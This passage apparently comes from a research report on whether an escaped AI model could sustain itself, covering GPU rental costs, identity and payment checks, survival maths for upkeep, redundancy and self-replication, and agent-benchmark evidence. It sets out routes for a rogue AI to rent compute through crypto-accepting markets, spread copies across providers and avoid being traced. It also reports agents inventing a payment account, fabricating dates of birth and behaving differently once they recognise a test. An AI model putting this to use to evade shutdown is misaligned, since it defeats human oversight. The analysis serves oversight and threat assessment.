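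The model might also lose some of its files when the account is suspended. Large GPU servers come with fast local disks, which Google describes as temporary storage not meant to survive a restart. The provider keeps anything on the permanent disks until it is deleted. Investigators who found the account before then might recover the weights, the scaffold and the model's notes about its other accounts.

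A declined card can also cut off more than the server it paid for. When Google suspends a billing account, the customer loses access to Gemini models too, even if the customer has prepaid for them. A scaffold-only agent that rented its server from Google and called Gemini from the same billing account would lose both at once.

### A month's rent for eight GPUs

Large models usually run on servers with eight GPUs. Nvidia's H100 is no longer its newest chip, but it is a reasonable basis for a budget because many companies rent it out and publish their prices. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives a range of about $2 to $12 per GPU per hour, and $2.73 on Akash, the marketplace for which Narahari writes. Jarvislabs, a GPU rental company, has charged $3.49 since 5 October (*NVIDIA H100 Price Guide 2026*, 2026).

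The large providers charge more. AWS charges $47.757 an hour for an eight-GPU server booked in advance for a block of time, according to the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). GPUPriceBook's *Cheapest H100 rental in 2026* (2026) listed on-demand prices in June of $10.98 per GPU an hour at Google and $12.29 at Microsoft.

The budget also has to cover storage and outgoing traffic, which are small by comparison. Two terabytes of disk space cost about $160 a month at a typical price of $0.08 per gigabyte. Fluence's *NVIDIA H100 Deep Dive* (2026) lists traffic fees of $0.08 at the large clouds. If that is per gigabyte, as is usual, a terabyte of outgoing data would add $80. The table assumes this combined $240 a month for every provider and a month of 720 hours.

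| Provider | Price per GPU-hour | Rent for eight GPUs | Total for the month | Income needed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash | $2.73 | $15,700 | $16,000 | $22 |
| Jarvislabs | $3.49 | $20,100 | $20,300 | $28 |
| AWS, paid in advance | $5.97 | $34,400 | $34,600 | $48 |
| Google Cloud | $10.98 | $63,200 | $63,500 | $88 |
| Microsoft Azure | $12.29 | $70,800 | $71,000 | $99 |

The two lowest figures are single-GPU prices multiplied by eight, and a customer would still have to find eight free GPUs in the same machine. Long contracts cost less. SemiAnalysis put a one-year contract at $2.35 per GPU-hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October. That comes to about $13,500 a month for eight GPUs, but it commits the customer to about $165,000 over the year, and few providers would accept that commitment from a stranger. Buying the server costs $400,000 or more, according to Fluence,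 and somebody then has to house and power it.

The money would pay for eight H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 in total. The server needs some of that for the conversations it is handling, which leaves perhaps 500 gigabytes for the model's weights. At one byte per parameter, which is common, that is enough for up to about 500 billion parameters. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would make room for about a trillion, usually with some loss of quality.

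The much larger Kimi K3, with 1.56 terabytes of weights, would need at least three of these servers. Three would cost about $61,000 a month from Jarvislabs or $104,000 from AWS. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from Air and colleagues' experiments would fit on a single H100, which costs about $2,500 a month from Jarvislabs.

To break even, the model would have to earn enough to cover its server rent and any fees. If it rented from Jarvislabs and found work through a freelance marketplace that kept 10 per cent, it would need to bring in about $22,600 a month. That means completing seven or eight $100 jobs every day for customers who paid on time. Renting the same server from AWS would require about 13 such jobs a day.

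Selling plain access to the model would probably be harder than selling finished work. If the server produced 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second around the clock, it would produce about 13 billion a month, and the AI would have to charge about $1.57 per million just to cover the Jarvislabs bill. The AI would compete with established companies that offer the same downloadable models, often on cheaper long-term contracts, and it would rarely sell every token it could produce.

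A rogue model might not need steady earnings if it started with enough money. For example, $100,000 would keep the Jarvislabs server running for almost five months. The bill is therefore a weak limit on short-term survival but a serious one over a year or more, particularly if the model ran several copies of itself.

A scaffold-only agent, which calls a commercial model instead of running its own, would spend nearly all its money on those calls. Google's permanent free allowance includes one very small virtual machine each month, which could be enough to run the scaffold, though the customer still needs a billing account in good standing. The agent could reduce its spending by working less, but this wouldn't save any money for a model that rented its own GPUs.

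### Smaller markets and cryptocurrency

Many smaller companies also rent out GPUs. Some own data centres, while marketplaces such as Vast.ai connect customers with machines owned by professional hosts or by people with a few spare GPUs. A customer typically registers with an email address and adds money to a balance before starting a machine. Most of these services accept cards, and several also accept cryptocurrency.

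Akash works somewhat differently because it runs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The customer describes the machine they want, and hosts bid to provide it. The customer places a deposit, and the host draws payment from it for as long as the machine runs. Customers can pay from a cryptocurrency wallet or by card through an Akash website.

Hosting services that take prepayment generally ask less of a new customer than AWS or Google does, largely because a host paid in advance can't be left with an unpaid bill. It therefore has less need to know who the customer is or to start everyone with a quota of zero. Card payments still carry some risk because the holder can dispute them later, so services may check them more carefully than cryptocurrency payments, which are hard to reverse. A regulated exchange normally has to verify the identity of anyone who buys cryptocurrency through it,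 much as a bank would.

The customer gives up some security in return. When the balance runs out, the customer seldom gets a month's grace, and the machine may stop within minutes. Small hosts also switch off their machines for their own reasons. A machine's owner can usually inspect what is running on it, so a model that rented from a stranger would risk exposing its weights and notes to that person.

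Requiring careful identity checks at the three largest clouds would affect most of the world's rented GPUs, but a deployment that needed only eight could rent them for less in these markets.

### Know-your-customer rules for computing

Rules against money laundering have required banks to identify their customers for decades. Some researchers want similar rules for companies that rent out computing power. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the best-known case for this in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They point out that export controls on chips are a blunt tool because chips are hard to take back once sold. A cloud provider, by contrast, can see how much computing power each customer uses and can cut off access at any time. If it also knew who its customers were, the government could learn of worrying AI projects early and act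 against particular users.

Egan and Heim focused on people who train powerful models, which can take thousands of GPUs for months. They proposed applying checks only above a certain amount of computing power, to spare everyone else the paperwork. That is sensible for their purpose, but a rogue deployment running on one or two servers would probably fall far below any such threshold. California's SB 1047, an advanced AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would probably have missed such a deployment too. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough power to train a very large model and to be able to shut down those customers' machines promptly.

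The US government's proposal for identity checks had no such threshold. In January 2024, the Commerce Department published a draft rule that would make American cloud infrastructure providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) traces the idea to an executive order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. The department was concerned with human attackers. Friedman's *Commerce Dept. proposes rule establishing parameters to verify foreign customers* (2024) reports its argument that foreign hackers had used American cloud services for theft and espionage and to target critical infrastructure.

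The draft would require each provider to write down and follow a *customer identification program*, with checks that depend on the risk a customer poses. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* notes that the program would extend to resellers, and that providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) states that the reporting requirement came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

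The trade association i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected to the rule, citing "grave concerns" about harm to a wide range of businesses and to users who value the privacy of their data. It also thought the rule would damage national security. The think tank ITIF agreed with the goal of keeping foreign attackers off American clouds but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed measures wouldn't work.

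The rule has stalled. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity Regulation in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no later step. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, also lists it as proposed, not enacted. President Trump removed much of the basis for the reports on AI training when he revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. The identity checks are based on Trump's own earlier order, so his administration could still finish that part, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

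Congress has since turned to the narrower question of whether Chinese companies can rent chips that American law forbids them to buy. At present they often can. The Commerce Department doesn't treat cloud computing as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). On 12 January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department do so. Latham & Watkins described the bill as awaiting action in the Senate Banking Committee, and it was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

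The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access and require licences for it, but it doesn't itself set out an identity check. Companies would probably need one anyway to know which customers to refuse. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, says companies will likely need to verify customers and keep transaction records. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, supports the bill but argues that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

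Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a second, milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, on 26 June 2026. It would allow but not require cloud providers to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

All three measures deal with foreign customers, but a rogue model would appear under whatever name was on the account. If that name belonged to an American, the measures would do little more than make the provider confirm the customer's nationality. An identity check for all customers would be more relevant, because it would make it harder to open an account in an invented name. It would not by itself reveal that a program was using a real person's account.

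### Accounts and payments for software agents

The usual sign-up process is designed for a person who will manage the account, but providers have begun to offer ways for an AI agent to do much of that work. In a guide for its Chinese regions, AWS explains how a customer can "have an agent manage Amazon resources on your behalf". After the customer signs in, AWS's software replaces the agent's credentials every 15 minutes. The customer must sign in again after at most 12 hours, so an agent with no other credentials would lose access within that time if the customer stopped cooperating. The customer still owns the account and receives the bill.

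Payment companies also tie an AI agent's purchases to a person. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced services that let an agent pay with a person's card. The cardholder approves the agent and can set spending limits. The card network gives the agent a substitute card number that works only for that agent, and the network can cancel this number without replacing the card. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, adds a *mandate*, a digitally signed statement of what the user has allowed the agent to buy. In a dispute, the merchant can use it to show that a person agreed to the purchase.

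These systems make it easier for an agent to pay for things without asking its user each time, but the agent can't be the customer. Software can't be a party to a contract, so a person or company has to hold the bank account and accept the terms, and is usually liable for what the agent buys. Someone would therefore receive the statements for a rogue deployment's spending. An attentive cardholder might notice a GPU bill of several hundred dollars a day almost immediately, while a large company with thousands of cloud charges might take much longer.

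An agent can technically use cryptocurrency without a person or company vouching for it. A wallet is essentially a pair of cryptographic keys, and a program can generate one without a bank or an application form. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol for payments between programs. When a program requests something that costs money, the server replies with the price. The program sends the payment and repeats its request, and the server delivers. The seller doesn't need to open an account for the buyer or issue an API key.

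A company may still be able to intervene. Payments through x402 usually use *stablecoins*, cryptocurrencies that keep their value close to a dollar. Circle, which issues one of the most widely used stablecoins, can freeze the coins at a particular address and has done so at the request of law enforcement. Some businesses that provide wallets for agents also identify the developer who sets them up.

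So far, x402 is most useful for small purchases, such as a single search or a piece of data. It doesn't replace the phone number, payment method and customer agreement that AWS requires before anyone can rent a server. On a market that accepts cryptocurrency, however, a customer can also pay for the server from a wallet, and the host may know the customer only by a blockchain address.

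## How small upkeep failures add up over time

None of the upkeep tasks described so far is especially hard to do once. But to last a year, a rogue deployment has to do all of them correctly every time or recover from its failures, and small chances of failure add up. The calculation below gives a rough sense of how fast, using illustrative numbers because nobody has measured how often a rogue agent would miss a renewal.

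### One deployment over one year

Suppose a deployment faces *n* upkeep events in a year and handles each one with probability *p*. Suppose also that the events are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't affect the others, and that a single failure ends the deployment for good. The chance that it is still running after a year is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

survival = pⁿ

For example, a model that runs on rented machines and hosts a public website would renew the site's certificate about 8 times a year under the 2029 rules. With 12 monthly bills, 4 key rotations, 1 domain renewal and 1 identity re-check, *n* comes to 26.

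| Chance of handling each event | Survives one year | Survives two years | Time until half of such deployments are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 97% | 95% | 27 years |
| 99% | 77% | 59% | 2.7 years |
| 95% | 26% | 7% | 6 months |

Even if an agent handled 19 out of 20 upkeep tasks correctly, about three in four such deployments would be gone within a year. If it handled 99.9 per cent correctly, upkeep failures would end very few of them.

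When failures are rare, survival depends almost entirely on *n* × (1 − *p*), the expected number of failures in a year. When *p* is 95 per cent, that number is 1.3. When *p* is 99.9 per cent, it is 0.026, or one failure every 38 years. Halving the number of events therefore helps about as much as halving the chance of failure at each one. A model with no website would have no certificate or domain to renew, which would leave 17 events and, with *p* at 95 per cent, raise its chance of surviving the year from 26 to 42 per cent.

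It makes more sense to count the occasions when something changes, such as the card expiring or the money running out, than to count every payment. With an eight-GPU server and a $500 payment threshold, Google would charge the card about 1,460 times a year, but those payments are far from independent, since a card that worked this morning will probably work this afternoon. The figure of 12 events a year is only a rough guess at how often something changes.

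### Spare copies and shared accounts

Engineers who can't make a part reliable enough often install several, a practice called *redundancy*. Suppose ten copies of a model each have a 26 per cent chance of lasting the year, independently of one another. The chance that all ten fail is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the chance that at least one survives is about 95 per cent.

Suppose the ten copies rent their machines through one account. They then share one set of bills and one identity check, 13 events in all, and a failure at any of them ends all ten copies. If each event has a 95 per cent chance of success, the account lasts the year with probability 0.95¹³, or about 51 per cent. If it does, at least one copy will almost certainly get through its own 13 remaining events, so the group's chance of lasting the year is also about 51 per cent, and it would be no higher with a hundred copies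 on the same account.

This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one event takes down many copies because they share a dependency. Nuclear engineers have studied the problem for decades, since a reactor's backup pumps are of little use if they all break together. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, lists the usual links between such parts in a handbook for risk analysts: the same design or manufacturer, the same maintenance, the same environment and the same conditions of use. The simplest method in the handbook splits a part's chance of failure, *Q*, in two. A fraction β of it comes from shared causes that take out the whole group, and the rest is independent:

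Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Even a small β, the share of each copy's failure risk that comes from shared causes, can account for most of the risk of losing every copy. If a copy has a 99 per cent chance of getting through each upkeep event, it has a 23 per cent chance of failing within the year. The chance that ten independent copies all fail in that time is about 1 in 2.4 million. If β is 5 per cent, the chance rises to about 1 in 90.

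*Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) compares estimates from several periods of how often redundant parts in American nuclear plants fail together. In a pair, between about 2 and 5 per cent of failure events hit both parts. In a group of eight, all eight failed in about 0.9 per cent of events according to the oldest estimate, which uses data from 1980 to 1995, and in less than 0.02 per cent according to the later ones. Larger groups were therefore less likely to fail completely. Copies of one agent might get less protection from redundancy, because they could share a payment card, a set of notes and all their code, whereas nuclear regulators require plants to keep backups separate.

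Ordinary software companies also discover shared dependencies only when they fail. On 19 May 2026, Google's automated systems suspended the main account of Railway, a company that hosts other people's software. According to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026), Railway had done nothing to cause the suspension, which took down all the software and databases that its 3 million users had on the platform. Railway's machines outside Google failed too, because part of the company's network infrastructure was at Google and those machines had only temporary copies of the routing information. Khanduri and De Arkland explain in *Railway GCP Account Suspension Incident Report* (2026) that the outage spread to everything as those copies expired.

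Google lifted the suspension about nine minutes after the problems began, according to TechRadar, but the outage lasted eight hours. The suspension was part of a sweep that also hit other customers, so ten copies with ten separate Google accounts could all fail from the same cause. A cautious operator would have to spread the copies over several providers and check that none of those providers relied on another.

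### Copies that make the same mistakes

Even with separate accounts and providers, the copies would all be the same AI model. If the model misreads a new kind of billing notice, every copy that receives the notice is likely to misread it. In the extreme case, where the copies always succeed or fail together, ten of them have the same 26 per cent chance as one.

Using different models would make the group more independent, though less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even those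 from different companies, which suggests that the problem won't disappear as models improve.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent.

A group of rogue copies doesn't need a majority, however, because one survivor is enough. At least one of the 15 models correctly answered 98.4 per cent of the Colombian questions, so all of them failed on about one question in 60. If their errors had been independent, they would all have failed on about one question in 33,000, even if each model was right only half the time. Exam questions differ from billing notices, but the comparison suggests that a mixed group would be noticeably safer than ten identical copies and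 much less safe than the formula for independent copies implies.

### Copies that make more copies

A deployment that can replace its losses may last much longer than one that starts with ten copies and never adds another. The standard model for this is a *birth-death process*, which biologists use for populations of animals or bacteria. Each copy makes new copies at an average rate of *b* a year and disappears at a rate of *d* a year. If a copy faces 26 upkeep events a year and has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each one, *d* is −26 × ln(0.95), or about 1.33 a year, so a copy lasts nine months on average.

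Let *q* be the chance that a line started by one copy eventually dies out. The next thing to happen to that copy is either that it disappears, with probability d/(b + d), or that it makes another copy, with probability b/(b + d). In the second case there are two copies, each with its own line, and both lines have to die out. That has probability q², so

q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q²

This equation has two solutions, *q* = 1 and *q* = d/b. If the copies disappear at least as fast as they multiply, the line is certain to die out. If they multiply faster, it dies out with probability d/b.

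| New copies per copy per year | Chance that the line eventually dies out |
|---|---|
| 1 | Certain |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 12 | 11% |

Copying can therefore be very slow and still offset a poor record on upkeep. The break-even rate is one successful copy every nine months, whereas Air and colleagues' agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy in the laboratory. Lines also face the greatest risk of dying out early. At two new copies a year, 49 per cent of all lines die out within the first year and 67 per cent die out eventually. A line that has grown to ten copies has less than a 2 per cent chance of dying out.

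A line of AI copies that is certain to die out eventually can still last a long time. If each copy makes an average of one new copy a year, about one line in 18 is still running after five years, compared with about one in 800 single copies that never replicate.

Each extra copy of even a small model would cost about $2,500 a month on rented machines, so a group of AI copies could grow only as fast as its income. If the group hijacked machines instead, the supply of suitable servers would limit its growth, although botnets (networks of hijacked computers) have lasted for years by replacing the machines they lose.

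Shared accounts undermine copying just as they undermine redundancy. If every new copy goes on the same account, the 13 shared events still cause failures that would end the whole line, at a rate of about 0.67 a year. However fast the copies multiply, the line has at most a 51 per cent chance of lasting one year and a 4 per cent chance of lasting five. To escape that limit, the copies would have to open new accounts faster than they lost old ones, and identity checks and quotas make opening accounts much slower than copying files.

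### Failures that an operator can repair

The survival formula is too pessimistic in one important way, because many lapses do no permanent damage. If an agent notices and repairs a fraction *r* of its failures in time, its effective success rate per event is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

An agent that handles 95 per cent of events and repairs none of its failures has a 26 per cent chance of lasting the year. If it repairs four out of five failures, its chance rises to 77 per cent, the same as for an agent that handles 99 per cent of events and repairs none. If it repairs 49 out of 50, its chance is 97 per cent.

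Companies that run large services rely heavily on repair. Google's engineers set an *error budget*, an amount of downtime they are willing to accept, rather than trying to prevent every outage. *Tenets of SRE*, an extract from O'Reilly's book on site reliability engineering, describes an outage as an expected part of innovation. Ilmo's *My notes on the SRE book* reports that Google found engineers with a *playbook*, written instructions for handling a problem, repaired failures about three times as fast as those who improvised. A scaffold with good notes could likewise help an agent repair failures faster.

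Written instructions help only if someone follows them. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports a survey of data centre operators by the Uptime Institute, which advises the industry on reliability. Asked how human error had contributed to outages, 59 per cent of respondents chose staff failing to follow procedures, more than any other answer. An agent doesn't get tired, but it can lose track of an instruction or decide that the instruction doesn't apply.

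A model running on its own server can replace an expired certificate or a deleted key for an outside service, but if it has no other copies, it can't pay an overdue bill once that server is off. If it always recovers from certificate and key failures but never from a failure in the other 14 events, and has a 95 per cent chance of handling each event successfully, its chance of surviving the year is 49 per cent. Spare copies are more useful if they can pay one another's overdue bills.

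An agent that recovers from a mistake can also learn from it. Suppose an agent faces 26 events a year, any of which would end it if mishandled. If it handles 95 per cent of them in its first year and 99 per cent in its second, because it has written down what went wrong, its chance of surviving both years is 20 per cent. Without that improvement, the chance would be 7 per cent. Most of the risk is still in the first year, when the agent has the least experience.

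### Whether the failure rate stays constant

The survival formula assumes that *p* is the same for every event. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tested a similar assumption over much shorter periods, using METR's results for agents on software and research tasks of different lengths. He found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task explained the results fairly well. Under that rule, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, as doubling *n* does in the survival formula.

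In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and accepted, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a new analysis in which the failure rate falls over time. The chance of still succeeding after time *t* is exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where *s* sets the timescale and *k* is about 0.6 for AI agents. A constant failure rate would mean *k* = 1. If upkeep followed the same pattern as the agents, a deployment with a 26 per cent chance of lasting one year would have a 13 per cent chance of lasting two years and a 3 per cent chance of lasting five. With a constant failure rate, those chances would be 7 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Nobody has shown that upkeep follows this pattern, since the tests lasted hours and did not involve renewals.

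*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows mathematically that a group's failure rate can fall even if none of its members improves. Suppose half of all rogue deployments handle 99.9 per cent of events, the other half handle 95 per cent, and none improves. In the first year, 62 per cent survive. Of those, 82 per cent also survive the second year, because most of the less reliable deployments have already failed. An investigator who finds a two-year-old rogue deployment should therefore assume that it is one of the more reliable ones and shouldn't expect it to fail soon.

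The failure rate could also rise as an agent takes on more upkeep. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao had a model carry out a series of steps and then asked for twice as many. Accuracy on the steps that both versions shared fell in all four experiments. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest single reason. An agent that kept records for ten copies might likewise handle each renewal less reliably than one that looked after one server.

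Measuring *p* precisely enough to settle these questions would be hard. Ord points out that two curves fit METR's data about equally well but differ by a factor of 20 on how long a task agents can complete with 99 per cent reliability. Precision matters because raising *p* from 99 to 99.9 per cent would cut the share of deployments lost in a year from about a quarter to almost none.

### Other causes of failure

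The 26 events leave out most of what goes wrong in real data centres. In the survey that Donnellan and colleagues report, 23 per cent of respondents named networking as the most common cause of their outages over the past three years, and 21 per cent named power. The listed answers did not include expired certificates or unpaid bills. In another of the institute's surveys, half of the operators had suffered an outage with a noticeable impact in the past three years. All of these operators have staff to repair the damage. A model on rented machines would also benefit from the provider's engineers, who look after the power and cooling, but it would have to handle its own software faults, so the true loss rate would be higher than the formula gives.

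A deployment that changes very little might avoid many of those faults. Ilmo's notes give Google's estimate that about 70 per cent of outages come from changes to a live system, such as a new version of a program. *Incidents*, an engineer's analysis of a different set of failures, also found that changes were the most common trigger, but that they caused only about a third of the harm to customers. The two figures measure different things, but both suggest that software often keeps working when people leave it alone. Upkeep is partly an exception, since a certificate expires even if nobody touches the server.

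Neglected systems can also have deadlines that nobody knows about. In November 2019, the server maker HPE learned that a fault in the built-in software of some of its solid-state drives would make them fail permanently after 32,768 hours of use, or about three years and nine months. A few months later, it learned of a similar fault that would make other drives fail at 40,000 hours. Customers could prevent both failures by installing a free update before the drives reached those limits.

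Keeping the data on several drives might not have helped. The Register (2019) quotes HPE's warning that drives put into service together would "likely fail nearly simultaneously". That seems to have happened to the website Hacker News on 8 July 2022, two years after a fix for the 40,000-hour fault came out. Its main server failed, and then so did the spare it had switched to. The Stack reports that the drive fault was the apparent cause and that the site recovered from backups. Ten copies of a model that all started on the same day, with the same software and settings, could share a similar unnoticed fault that stops them all at about the same time, even if none of them had made a mistake.

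### Revocation isn't random

All these calculations treat losses as accidents. Some revocations are close to accidental, as when Google's sweep caught Railway by mistake, and one could add them to the loss rate. A deliberate attempt to shut down a rogue model is different because investigators choose what to revoke and when. They would look for the dependency that the most copies shared, and could prepare quietly and close several accounts on the same day, so that no surviving copy had time to pay a bill or start a replacement.

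Having many copies could make a rogue AI easier to find. Suppose each copy has a 5 per cent chance of attracting attention in a year, and that anyone who finds one copy can trace the rest through payment records or shared notes. The chance that the AI goes unnoticed for the year is then 95 per cent with one copy, 60 per cent with ten and 8 per cent with fifty. Extra copies protect the group against lapses in upkeep, but each one also gives investigators another chance to find them all, unless the operator can keep the copies from being linked.

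## How well AI agents keep a long-running operation going

The survival formula needs a figure for how reliably an agent handles each upkeep task. The nearest evidence comes from trials that left an AI agent in charge of something for days, weeks or a simulated year. Most of them involve shops, partly because a bank balance is easy to score. Running a shop also has much in common with keeping a server online, since the agent has to remember what it has ordered, read its email and have money in the account when a bill arrives.

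### A simulated year with a vending machine

The best-known simulation is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), released in February 2025 by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. It tests *long-term coherence*, the ability to keep doing a job sensibly over a long period. Each step, such as ordering stock or setting a price, was very simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorated as a run went on. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to restock its vending machine before the goods had arrived, decided that the business had failed and announced that it was closing. When the daily fee of $2 kept coming out of its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns had no clear link to when the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can consider at once, filled up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have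 prevented them.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version. The agent starts with $500 and has a year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers online, orders by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. Suppliers may overcharge it, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agent can take notes and set reminders. If it fails to pay the $2 fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

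The best scores have roughly tripled in a year. The table combines early results from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, later results from Andon Labs' leaderboard, and the November 2026 standings from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

| Model | Average balance after a simulated year |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 |
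| Gemini 3 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |

According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. The leading model earns about a quarter of that.

For persistence, the size of the balance matters less than whether the business survived. Andon Labs runs each model five times and publishes the average balance with a margin of error. A bankrupt run ends with almost nothing, so even one among the five would raise the margin to at least a quarter of the average. The margins for the top ten models on the leaderboard are all smaller than that, so probably none of their 50 runs went bankrupt. If all 50 survived, the chance of failing within a year for the ten models as a group is below about 6 per cent, with 95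 per cent confidence. Five runs are far too few to show the same for any one model, because a model that went bankrupt 45 per cent of the time would still survive all five about one time in 20.

It is also easier for an agent to keep running in the simulation than on a rented server. The fee comes out of its account automatically, so the agent only needs to have enough money. It never has to remember a due date, replace a card or prove its identity.

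Claude Fable 5.2 realised that it was in a test and remembered details from the benchmark's paper. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. It placed small orders, missed the wholesale discounts, and paid 40 per cent more than it needed to for the same goods. According to 新智元, Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the model's poor score, and that memory failures also contributed. We can't tell how the model would have behaved if it had thought the suppliers were real.

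*AutoVend* (2026), a newer simulation of vending operations, argues more generally that a final balance does little to explain why an agent succeeded or failed. It tracks performance at individual sites and over time. Measuring upkeep would also mean counting the bills that arrived and how many of them the agent handled correctly.

### Shops with real customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried a similar job with real goods in Project Vend, in which an AI called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first phase lasted about a month in early 2025 and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, the model could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers and change prices. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests.

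Claudius was much worse at keeping its facts straight. It repeatedly set the wrong prices and made up a Venmo payment account, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI's Operational Failures*. On 1 April it insisted that it could deliver products in person while wearing a blazer, and it sent panicked messages to the building's security staff. Employees also talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius". The invented account is the most relevant mistake here, because an agent that sends customers to a nonexistent account won't receive the money it needs to pay its rent.

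The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop with newer models and better tools, including software for keeping customer records. The company also added machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic's chart of profits across all locations shows that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on. One of the most useful changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to look up prices and delivery dates before quoting them. This fits with Google's finding that its engineers repaired failures faster with written instructions, and it suggests that an agent's reliability depends on its scaffold as well as its model. But Anthropic kept changing the setup throughout, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the scaffold and how much from the model.

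Claudius remained easy to fool. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* lists legal errors and manipulation by customers as the main remaining problems. In a related trial at the Wall Street Journal, an agent with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. It went bankrupt after reporters talked it into giving away its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Few people would try so hard to trick a program that renews certificates, but an agent that had to sell something to pay for its server would deal with strangers who could gain by tricking it.

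In 2026, Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of larger premises, including a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Luna, the agent that manages the shop and its human staff, dismissed an employee in August who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote, and that someone had to remind it. By September, the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to a report that Slashdot links to. The café, run by an agent called Mona, was doing good business two weeks after it started, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

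Luna had written the policy but didn't look at it when it mattered. This lapse is a reason to doubt that good notes will solve the memory problem. An agent could just as easily write down when its domain name expires and then never open the file.

### Agents that start their own businesses

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tested newer models with less guidance. On 30 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real online businesses of their choosing, with $1,000 per business. After 77 hours, all 15 had lost money.

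| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

At those rates, the original $1,000 would have lasted Fable's businesses about 16 days and Astra's about 36. These figures are rough, because three days is a short time to build a business and much of the money went on advertising that might have paid off later. Still, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Fable turned 1.7 per cent of ad clicks into sales, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical human-run business.

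Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses and filed 21 requests for human help. Fable refused to enter a false date of birth on a sign-up form. Neon handled tasks that the others had passed to a person, but it twice made up a date of birth to do so. Software has no date of birth, so the models had to lie or ask for help with ordinary forms. An escaped model willing to lie would face fewer such obstacles, at least until a provider asked for proof. Fable's and Astra's refusals reflect the values their developers trained into them, so they are little evidence of what the models could have done.

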